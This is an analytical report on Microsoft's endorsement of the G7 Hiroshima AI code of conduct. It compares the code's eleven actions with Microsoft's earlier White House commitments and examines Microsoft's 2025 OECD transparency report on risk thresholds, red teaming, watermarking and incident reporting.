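# Microsoft's October 2023 endorsement of the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct

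## What the G7 code asks of AI developers

In October 2023 Microsoft endorsed the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems ("the G7 code"), a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that build the most capable AI. The G7 published the list on 30 October. It is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Outsiders can check the endorsement against the published actions and against Microsoft's April 2025 description of how it applies them, which it gave in answer to a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

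### From the Hiroshima summit to the October text

The code grew out of one sentence in the communiqué from the G7's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. They suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation, but asked only for talks at this stage. Days later, at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council on 31 May, the European Commission first announced that it planned to work on a code, according to its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023).

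In a statement on 7 September 2023, the G7 digital and technology ministers promised to give their leaders a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct based on those principles. They drew on an OECD report about the risks that most concerned G7 governments and listed ten principles that the final documents might contain.

All ten of the ministers' September points reappear, in the same order, as the first ten actions of the code, but some are stronger and others weaker. The ministers wrote of safety measures before deployment, while action 1 covers all of development and the period after release. Action 4 now includes incident reporting. However, "alignment with" international technical standards became adoption "where appropriate".

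The G7 added the eleventh action, on data, in October. On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey of stakeholders on the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The heading of the draft's eleventh principle called for "data input controls and audits", and developers were to commit to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and any data that could give a model harmful capabilities. Two weeks later, the revised text no longer mentioned audits or harmful capabilities, and it only "encouraged" developers to take appropriate measures. It also added the words "where technically feasible" to the principle on watermarking.

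The G7 leaders issued their statement on 30 October with the principles and the code attached (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, and the UK held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. It sets no size or capability threshold. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), think the G7 probably left the definition loose so that the code could keep up with the technology.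 The loose definition also leaves each company to decide which of its systems count.

The G7 code asks organisations to follow all its actions "in line with a risk-based approach", putting more effort into more dangerous systems. Its wording varies in strength, which matters when judging whether a company did what it endorsed. Mostly, the code says organisations "should" do something, while in softer passages it only encourages them. In a few places it says organisations "commit" to something, which is odd language for voluntary guidance but makes sense in a document that companies were going to endorse.

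Three of the actions deal with testing and the management of risk. Under action 1, by far the longest, developers should find, assess and reduce risks at every stage, using both their own testers and independent outsiders. One method that the G7 mentions is red teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release, and developers should document what they do and try to keep datasets and decisions traceable. The G7 picks out seven kinds of risk:

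- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, for example where a system controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and society, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
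- chain reactions that could damage a whole city, field of activity or community

Developers "commit" to "devote attention" to the listed risks, "as appropriate", when they design their tests, and to work with others across sectors to assess and adopt measures that reduce those risks. The code does not define how much of either is enough. The tests are meant to keep systems from posing "unreasonable risks", but the G7 set no level of danger at which a developer must delay or cancel a release.

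Action 2 extends this work past release, when developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse and deal with them. Under Action 5, developers should write, publish and regularly update policies for managing risk, and train their staff in them. For example, a company whose model is good at chemistry might hire outside chemists to try to extract instructions for a nerve agent, strengthen the model's refusals, and ask the chemists to try again. After release, it might pay a bounty to anyone who finds a way round those refusals. It would state in its published policy who inside the company can stop a launch.

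Action 6, on security, has fewer escape clauses than most of the code's actions. Developers should protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself) from hackers and from their own employees. They should store the weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep a process for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In practice, a developer might give only a few dozen engineers access to the weights of an unreleased model and set an alarm for any large transfer. Outsiders can rarely see any of this, so readers of a company's public report have to take most of it on trust.

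Disclosure is easier to check. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems, and outsiders can see whether they have. The G7 suggests four kinds of content: details of the safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's capacities and limits, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of red teaming. A company launching a chatbot might publish a report saying how often testers got past its safeguards and warning hospitals against using it for diagnosis. Developers still have some discretion, because the G7 did not define "significant" and offered the four kinds of content as examples.

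Action 4 is looser. Developers should "work towards" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and incidents with one another, governments, researchers and civil society. For example, a developer that discovered a new way to bypass safeguards might warn its competitors and a public agency before the method spread. But the G7 named no body to receive such warnings, set no deadline for them and did not define "incident". It also said that reporting should safeguard intellectual property.

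Action 7 covers provenance, meaning evidence of where a piece of content came from. It asks developers to attach data to AI-generated content that identifies the service or model behind it, though not the user. They should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system. For example, the maker of an image generator could embed an invisible watermark in each picture and run a website where anyone can upload a picture to test it. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Marking is expected only "where technically feasible" and, in the detailed text, only where also "appropriate". These exceptions are broad enough that a company could reasonably argue that no reliable watermark exists for a short passage of text, and so do nothing about text.

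The two actions on research and priorities are the easiest to meet. In action 8, organisations "commit" to conduct, support and invest in research on safety, security and trustworthiness, with attention to matters such as bias, the protection of children and the environmental cost of AI. In action 9, they should give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, particularly the climate crisis, health and education, and support digital literacy. For example, a developer might fund university research on why models give false answers, build a flood-forecasting system and offer teachers a free course. Although action 8 uses the word "commit", it doesn't specify an amount of money or share of staff. Action 9 doesn't include a way to tell whether a company has put these problems ahead of its commercial products or only added a side project.

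In action 10, the G7 encourages organisations mainly to help write international technical standards, and also to use them "where appropriate". For example, an AI company could send engineers to the committee drafting a common format for labels on AI-generated images, then adopt the format in its own products.

Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to limit harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. For example, a developer might remove names and addresses from its training text, then test whether the finished model can still reproduce private details. The G7 says such measures "could" be suitable. The action uses "should" only once, to say that organisations should comply with the law, which already binds them.

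### The principles beside the code

The code is easy to confuse with the guiding principles published alongside it, because their 11 headings are almost identical. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is for organisations that develop or use advanced AI systems and, "when and as applicable", everyone else involved with AI. The code is for developers and goes into more detail. Only the code lists seven risks, suggests what a transparency report should contain and sets out a process for repairing vulnerabilities.

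The code is more detailed than the principles published with it, but not always stricter. Under the eleventh principle, "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported", whereas the code lists transparency among the measures a developer could take. A company that endorsed only the code therefore accepted a slightly weaker expectation about training data than the principles contain.

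The G7 ministers completed the package in their statement of 1 December 2023, where they endorsed a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" made up of the OECD report, the principles, the code and joint projects. They also formally extended the principles to all AI actors and added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and the responsible use of AI, but left the code at 11 actions.

### Voluntary, and without a place to sign

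The code is not legally binding. The G7 describes it as "voluntary guidance" for organisations to follow while governments work out more lasting rules, and it includes no fines, inspectors or compliance deadline. In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders "call on" developers to commit to applying it. In the code, they promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others, but they had none ready. The same day, the European Commission presented the code as an international complement to the legally binding AI Act that the EU was then finalising.

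Habuka and Socol de la Osa class the voluntary G7 code as soft law, meaning rules that no court enforces directly but that still influence behaviour. Companies may follow such a code because they expect regulation, business partners may refer to it in contracts, and it can play a part in decisions about liability. These are general observations about soft law, and the two scholars do not present a case in which a court held a developer to this code.

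It is unclear whether a company could formally sign the code in October 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called on AI developers to "sign and implement" it as soon as possible, and the Commission added that the first signatories "will be announced in the near future". But the code has no signature page. The G7 wrote only that organisations "may endorse" it, without explaining how, and the leaders' statement does not mention signing.

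Companies' actions at launch fit the looser reading. Inflection AI, an American start-up, declared its support alongside "a group of leading AI companies" in a website post, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which reproduced all 11 actions. The company said that in July it had signed up to the White House commitments, a set of voluntary AI safety promises to the US government, but it did not mention signing the G7 code. A month after the launch, the G7 ministers welcomed the organisations that had "already given statements" of support and said they planned a website listing those committing to the code.

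When Japan launched a group of countries supporting the process in May 2024, Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that the list of committed organisations would follow "after 2024". A year later, the official page, *Supporters* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, had headings for member countries and a "Partners' Community", but none for signatories of the code. The Commission may have known of an arrangement that never became public, but on the published record there was no formal way to sign when the code launched. A company endorsed it by announcing its endorsement in its own words.

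## What Microsoft promised in October 2023

### A statement that is hard to find

Microsoft's announcement of its endorsement does not appear where it would be expected. The archive of Microsoft's policy blog has no posts between 27 October 2023 and 2 November, when Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote about cybersecurity. The Japanese foreign ministry's page for the G7 leaders' statement contains only the G7's own documents. No news report or later Microsoft publication quoting the announcement has been found either. It is still unknown who spoke for the company on 30 October, where, and in what words.

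The evidence for the endorsement is therefore indirect. On the day of the launch, Inflection AI wrote that a group of leading companies supported the code, but did not name them. The closest Microsoft itself comes to confirming its endorsement is in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers the OECD questionnaire and mentions "fulfilling our voluntary commitments to submit this Report". The OECD only opened the questionnaire in February 2025, so Microsoft probably promised to fill it in sometime after October 2023. The phrase shows that Microsoft later considered itself committed to taking part, but not what it said at the launch.

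What Microsoft promised depends on the verb it used. Welcoming the code means only being glad that it exists, supporting it means agreeing with its contents, and committing to it means promising to act on it. The G7 leaders "welcome" the code in their statement, and Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) uses the verb "support". The G7 leaders wanted developers to commit, and their ministers asked for this again in a statement on 1 December (G7, 2023). Unless the announcement turns up, the cautious reading is that Microsoft publicly backed the code but has not been shown to have promised to carry out each of the 11 actions.

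### The run-up

Microsoft had been talking about an international code for three months. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the voluntary White House commitments on AI safety. The same day, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, Smith endorsed all of them and added several of Microsoft's own. He hoped the White House commitments would contribute to discussions about "what an effective international code of conduct might look like".

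On 5 October, in Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Japan*, Smith called for an international framework that would connect national rules, so that a system certified as safe in one country would also qualify as safe in another. His model was civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common safety standards, so an airliner can fly from Tokyo to New York without being refitted on the way. Smith praised Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process and said that Microsoft looked forward to supporting such efforts "in the months and years to come".

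The aviation comparison set a standard that the G7 code did not meet. Other countries accept an aircraft certificate because an authority has checked the aircraft. The code had no inspectors and no certificate, so a company that followed every action would still have had no official proof to show a regulator in another country. Smith also wrote that the G7 ministers had endorsed a code in September, but they had endorsed "developing" one, and the text was not yet public.

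Three days before the launch, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, published *Progress with our AI commitments*, an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. She mentioned the Hiroshima process once, in a list of government efforts, and measured progress against the White House commitments. She reported that Microsoft had enlarged its AI red team and begun automatically labeling Bing Image Creator pictures as AI-generated. Its September research grants had gone to 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries. It had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on the most capable models, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

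Before the launch, Microsoft had supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for such models in a longer paper for the UK government. Licensing would have been far stricter than anything in the G7 code it was about to endorse.

### The 11 actions beside the July promises

Before it endorsed the code, Microsoft had already made commitments to the White House, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta and OpenAI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight commitments, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust. Microsoft (2023) also published 14 promises of its own. Some explain how it would carry out the White House commitments, while others go beyond them.

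Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart among the G7's 11 actions. The three actions without a counterpart cover governance policies, international standards and data.

| Action in the G7 code | White House commitments | Microsoft's own July list | New in October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks | Red teaming inside and outside the company | Independent testers for high-risk systems; a safety plan before training a highly capable model | No |
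| 2. Deal with problems after release | Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | Continuous monitoring; a bug bounty | No |
| 3. Report capabilities and limits | Public reports on the same subjects | Documentation for models, with summaries of red teaming | No |
| 4. Share information on risks and incidents | Sharing among companies and governments | An exchange on threats to highly capable models | Slightly: a wider circle of recipients |
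| 5. Publish governance and risk policies | No separate commitment | An annual transparency report; use of a US risk framework | Partly |
| 6. Secure the systems | Protection of model weights | Encryption, access controls and action on insider threats | No |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Marking of audio and visual content | Signed data attached to AI images | Slightly: content of any kind |
| 8. Research risks | Research on risks to society | Model access for academics | No |
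| 9. Address global challenges | AI for society's greatest challenges | No separate promise | No |
| 10. Develop and use international standards | No separate commitment, but a pledge to work with standards bodies | Work in standards organisations | Partly |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | No separate commitment | No separate promise | Yes |

Some of the matches are nearly word for word. CDIA, a US trade association for the consumer data industry, summarised one White House commitment as reports on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Action 3 of the G7 code uses almost the same words, which suggests that its drafters drew on the American text. On security, Microsoft's July list was more exact than the code. The company promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, where applicable, while the code covers secure storage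 and limited access in more general terms.

In one respect, the table makes Microsoft's promises look stronger than they were. Many of the most capable models Microsoft sold in 2023 came from OpenAI, its close partner, and for those Microsoft promised in July only to refer customers to OpenAI's own red teaming results. It promised outside red teaming only for "new and highly capable foundation models" that it might train itself in future. Microsoft had some say over OpenAI's releases through a joint safety board, which the two companies had set up in 2021 and which reviewed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. But the G7 wrote its code for organisations that develop AI, and Microsoft was partly a developer and partly a reseller, so it is debatable how much of action 1 was Microsoft's responsibility for GPT-4.

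Action 5, on governance, is the first of the three actions that went beyond the White House commitments. Microsoft had largely covered it independently in July, when it promised an annual report on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI. It had also promised to apply the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and to attest in customer contracts that it was doing so. The attestation is firmer than anything in action 5, since a customer can enforce a contract.

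Action 10 of the code, which concerns international standards, was only partly new for Microsoft. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported that the White House commitments included a pledge to work with standards-setting bodies. Microsoft added that it would take part in standards organisations and report progress on safety evaluation to the White House at the end of 2023. However, the only general framework it promised to implement was American. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, the policy paper for Japan that Smith's October post introduced, did discuss ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was then a few months from publication. The paper called it an important framework for companies and governments to use.

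The G7 code went beyond Microsoft's 14 promises mainly on data, since none of them deals with what goes into a training set or with the rights of the people who wrote it. Microsoft had taken two related steps in September 2023, which it later described in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). It offered to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, and to pay any damages, as long as the customers had used the required safeguards. This protects customers but not authors whose books are in the training data. Microsoft also gave website owners more control over how its services used their content, which was closer to what the G7 had in mind.

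So the only action without an earlier promise behind it was number 11, which is also among the most weakly worded in the code.

### What other companies said

Inflection AI gave a fuller endorsement. It listed the actions and wrote "we support them all", so a reader can hold it to any one of them. It also wrote that the code "commits us" to high standards, although it promised no particular change to its own practices. Its main argument was that the code, which built on the White House commitments, would make them operate "not just in the US but globally".

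Anthropic was more guarded. In its post of 5 November, it supported the code and wrote that the code "will inform our development and deployment practices", alongside the White House commitments. That wording allows Anthropic to decide against parts of the code. Anthropic also thought the code could become a baseline for best practice and national regulation, but only if governments and companies endorsed it widely.

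The software industry trade association BSA also welcomed the process, calling it "an important vehicle for international collaboration" in its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023). The comments addressed the principles published alongside the code and did not commit BSA's members to anything.

### Did the endorsement cost Microsoft anything?

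A sceptic could say that Microsoft promised little that was new. Eight of the actions repeated what it had already told the White House, its own July list covered much of two more, and the last was a weak commitment. The company also already had staff for the work. Smith wrote in early October that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI and that they had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. The group had grown to more than 400 people by the end of the year, but Microsoft was planning to expand it before the code existed.

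The G7 code did not fix the main weakness of the earlier promises. Fortune (2023) reported in July that the White House commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, and the October code didn't either. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the July promises in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules. The G7 code was not much of an advance by that standard, because it was also voluntary.

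Inflection AI gave the best reply, that the code extended promises made to one government to a wider group. In September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) had announced new participants including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia. That brought the total to 15 companies, but they had made their promises only to the US government. A company that endorsed the G7 code gave six other governments and the European Union a commitment they could cite against it. Unlike the code, several of Microsoft's July promises also made sense only in the United States, such as its support for a national registry of high-risk AI systems and its work with the National Science Foundation.

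The promise also depended less on American politics because it had a wider audience. The Biden administration, which negotiated the White House commitments, left office in January 2025, and the OECD opened its questionnaire on the G7 code the next month.

This reply is stronger as a point about politics than about engineering. Microsoft sells much the same AI products in Tokyo, Paris and Washington, and a model that it has tested for American customers does not need testing again for Japanese ones. Extending the July promises abroad therefore required little extra work. Microsoft mainly risked its reputation, and that risk was small in October 2023 because nobody was yet checking whether it kept the promises.

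### How Microsoft described the code in 2024

Microsoft said little about the code in the months that followed. On 7 February 2024 Amanda Craig, senior director of public policy in its Office of Responsible AI, gave evidence to Canada's parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2024), she said that Microsoft was also paying attention to work in the G7 "to define a global standard or global code of conduct". The finished code had by then been public for more than three months, but she did not say that Microsoft had endorsed it. She may have meant the work still to come, such as the G7's promised monitoring tools, or she may have been speaking imprecisely.

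The company's first transparency report, in May 2024, would have been an obvious place to do so. Microsoft was already doing several of the things the code sets out for developers, and the report is an example of the disclosure in action 5. It also includes results from outside testing. NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, tried to make the image generator Microsoft Designer illustrate false stories about politics and world affairs. Of the 275 images it produced, 12 per cent had problematic content. Microsoft then strengthened its safeguards and reran the prompts that had failed, and the share was 3.6 per cent.

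Yet Microsoft traced this work to other promises. In the foreword, Smith and Crampton presented the report as fulfilling the company's July 2023 pledge to publish one every year. The plans for outside red teaming refer to the White House commitments, which are also listed under 2023 in a timeline of the company's responsible AI work. The pages on international work cover ISO/IEC 42001 and a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI that 193 countries had adopted. The main text does not mention the G7 or the Hiroshima code.

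## Microsoft's April 2025 report to the OECD

### How the questionnaire came about

When the G7 published its code, it promised to develop ways to monitor whether companies applied it. Italy took this up during its 2024 G7 presidency. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group asked the OECD to find a suitable method, in line with the G7's Trento Declaration of 15 March. G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June.

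Microsoft was a member of the task force that informed the design of the reporting framework. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members, 14 of them companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So the companies that would answer the questions helped to shape them. They were well placed to know which questions a developer could answer, but they had little reason to ask for figures that might embarrass them. The OECD did not publish what each member contributed.

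The OECD ran a pilot from July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, but the UK government did not name them. The pilot questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), quoted each action in the code before asking about it. Participants wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions and explain key terms, and some worried about the confidentiality of their answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

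The OECD's final questionnaire is shorter than the pilot and in places less demanding. In the pilot, the OECD asked what metrics a company used to evaluate risk. In the final version, it asks whether the company uses any, and "with what caveats". The OECD also dropped a question about the checkpoints at which a company tests its systems, although testing at several checkpoints is one of the more concrete expectations in action 1.

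The OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2025) named Microsoft among 13 companies that had "already pledged to complete the inaugural framework". Microsoft was probably referring to this pledge when it said, on filing, that it was fulfilling "voluntary commitments". If so, the commitment was to complete the questionnaire, which is much narrower than a promise to carry out the 11 actions.

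Microsoft filed its report on the day of the deadline. Later in April, the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, which it listed in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The list includes a school, Fayston Preparatory, but not Amazon, which had pledged a report.

### Seven sections for eleven actions

The OECD's final questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections, each marked with the actions it covers.

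| Section | Actions | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the company classifies risks and tests systems |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it protects model weights, privacy and copyright |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which test results it publishes |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | How it trains staff and records incidents |
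| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | What safety research it supports |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | Which projects serve the UN's development goals |

This arrangement avoids repetition but makes it harder to judge a company against the code. To see how Microsoft applies action 10, on technical standards, a reader has to consult five sections. Action 4, on sharing information, is spread over four.

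Companies confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD checks that they have answered every question and the links work, but does not verify the substance of the answers, as Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) explained at the launch. The OECD lists companies that commit to the code and complete the form, but the listing does not certify that they comply with the code.

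### Dangerous capabilities and the promise to pause

In answers totaling more than 10,000 words, Microsoft did not credit the G7 code for any of its practices. It did credit other influences, for example linking its new 2024 policies on developing and releasing models partly to the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

The OECD's opening question is how a company classifies risks. Microsoft's main answer for its most capable models was a policy it had published two months earlier, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Under this policy it tracks three "high-risk capabilities":

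- significant help to someone who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research

The weapons and cyberattack categories correspond to risks in action 1 of the G7 code, and the autonomy category overlaps with a risk in the code about models that train other models. Microsoft handles bias, disinformation and most other risks through its general programme, which is based on the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building and releasing AI systems.

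Under the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks for general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It screens any model it expects to be at the frontier, and any that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to pre-train. It screens them during pre-training, afterwards and before release, and then at least every six months.

If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it in more depth. They try to bring out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical on each of the three capabilities. On weapons, a model rates medium if it gives some help to an expert with a PhD who is developing a known threat. It rates high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general scientific education who wants to develop and deliver one.

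Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, it must first add protections that reduce the risk to medium or below. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its methods improve.

This is firmer than the G7 code. The G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but it set no thresholds and described no procedure for stopping. Even so, it would be hard to show that Microsoft had broken its promise, because its own executives or their delegates interpret phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and make the final decision on release. Microsoft also wrote the policy mainly for models that its own teams build, so it is unclear how far the policy covers the OpenAI models that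 Microsoft sells.

Microsoft wrote that the policy had its "genesis" in a different agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and 15 other organisations made in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The policy's pause clause comes from the second of these commitments.

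Days before the G7 published its Hiroshima code, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had already defined some capability thresholds that would trigger a review by their joint safety board. The code may still have had some indirect influence, because the UK government named it among the agreements that the Seoul commitments built on.

### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

For finished products, Microsoft looks at how people will use them and identifies restricted, unsupported and sensitive uses. Restricted uses have specific limits set by its Office of Responsible AI. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Sensitive uses could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must report sensitive uses to the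 Office of Responsible AI, which reviews them and usually adds requirements.

Employees submitted 396 cases for this review in 2024, and 77 per cent involved generative AI. Microsoft did not report how many of the projects it changed, delayed or refused, so the figures show that staff use the process but not how strict it is.

One of the report's two case studies, on Smart Impression, gives more detail. The tool drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report, and the reviewers worried mainly that a summary wouldn't match the radiologist's findings. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a busy radiologist can approve a draft with a mistake in it. Microsoft wrote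 that it had measured how often drafts contained invented findings or left out real ones, but it did not give the results.

Microsoft had been reviewing sensitive uses since 2019, before the code existed. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* described an early refusal, in which Microsoft rejected as "premature" a California police department's request to use real-time facial recognition with its body-worn and dashboard cameras.

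### Red teaming and automated measurement

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security weaknesses, and later expanded the team's work to other risks. The team, which is part of Microsoft but independent of its product teams, tests the systems and models that Microsoft considers high-risk by attacking them. Product teams generally test everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch.

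Before Microsoft released a voice version of its Copilot assistant in 2024, internal and external red teams attacked both the finished product and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that it runs on. One danger was that the assistant might imitate a real person's voice, so the developers added a filter that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices on offer. Microsoft did not disclose how often the attacks succeeded, before or after the filter.

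These practices also predate the code. In July 2023 Microsoft promised that experts independent of the product teams would red team its high-risk systems before deployment. Three days before the G7 published the code, Microsoft described its red team's expansion and linked the work to the White House commitments.

Red teaming finds problems, and Microsoft uses automated measurement to estimate how common they are. The measurement involves the system under test, a model that plays a hostile user, and a model that acts as judge. Suppose Microsoft wants to know how often an assistant reproduces copyrighted song lyrics. The model playing the user tries in many conversations to get the lyrics out of the assistant. The judge then marks each conversation according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare its marks with those of human reviewers, adjust the instructions where the marks differ,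 and calculate how often the assistant reproduced lyrics.

Microsoft explained this method clearly but published none of the rates. It also did not report how often the judge agreed with humans, which readers would need to know before trusting any rate.

When the OECD asked about caveats, Microsoft answered that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI were "nascent". It added that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings" and cover fewer languages than the models do. This is the most candid answer in the report, although it concerns the whole field and not a particular Microsoft product.

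Microsoft had also promised "systematic measurement" in July 2023. It divides the work into mapping, measuring and managing risks, an approach it took from the US standards institute NIST, as it explained in its submission to the UK government in October 2023. In 2024 it extended the tests to audio, copyrighted material and election information. The election tests were part of a wider effort that year, when Microsoft and 26 other technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections.

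### Incidents, labels and data

Microsoft handles AI incidents mostly through a security process it has used for two decades. Outside researchers report problems through an online portal, and employees can report them anonymously. After each incident, staff review what happened and track the fixes.

The newest element is an agreement among the companies in the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement closely fits action 4 of the G7 code, but Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to help set up such an exchange, so the code was probably not the reason for it.

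Microsoft's work on labelling began even earlier, in 2021, when it co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity to write an open standard for recording where a piece of media came from. By 2023 Microsoft was attaching signed data to every image that OpenAI's DALL-E models produced in five Microsoft products. In September 2024 it added an invisible watermark to DALL-E images from its Azure cloud service. The watermark is meant to survive cropping and resizing, and can help recover the signed data if someone removes it.

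Action 7 names watermarking, and Microsoft added this watermark after the code came out. It is therefore one of the practices the code is more likely to have encouraged, but Microsoft presented it as part of a broader push to improve industry practice. Microsoft described no equivalent mark for text, only notices telling people that they are using an AI system.

Action 11, which covers data, was the only action in the code without an earlier promise behind it, so any change the code made at Microsoft would most likely appear there. On privacy, Microsoft wrote that customers who fine-tune a model have exclusive use of their training data and the resulting model, and can delete both. It also said it won't store or process customers' data outside the region they specify without permission. These terms are for business customers. On the data used to build its own models, Microsoft wrote only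 that its documentation typically includes "high level information" about sources.

On copyright, Microsoft pointed to its 2023 offer to defend customers against infringement claims, which it extended to resellers in 2024. It also respects the signals that website owners use to keep crawlers away, as search engines have for decades. But it treated this as a courtesy, and wrote that there is "no basis in copyright law" for rightsholders to prevent AI training on publicly available work. It cited no statute or court decision and did not say which country's law it meant, though seven countries and the EU had agreed to the code it was reporting under.

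### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check Microsoft's answer about dangerous capabilities against the Frontier Governance Framework. The three definitions match word for word, and the promise to pause is the same in slightly different wording. Microsoft therefore described its policy accurately, but the comparison can't show whether staff follow it.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft also promised to publish each model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations. Its report to the OECD two months later contains no risk classification for any model. Microsoft may have had nothing to publish yet, since many of its own models were built for speed and efficiency and may never have needed a full assessment. It did not say whether it had assessed any models.

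Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's answer about incidents. The company wrote that "No incident-level events in 2024 were a result of AI system malfunctions" or of problems during harmless use, and that every incident involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get round their security. It did not define an "incident-level event", say how many there were or list them. If an assistant gave a patient dangerous advice, Microsoft might count that as a malfunction or decide that it fell below the threshold, so whether the claim is true may depend on how strictly the term is defined.

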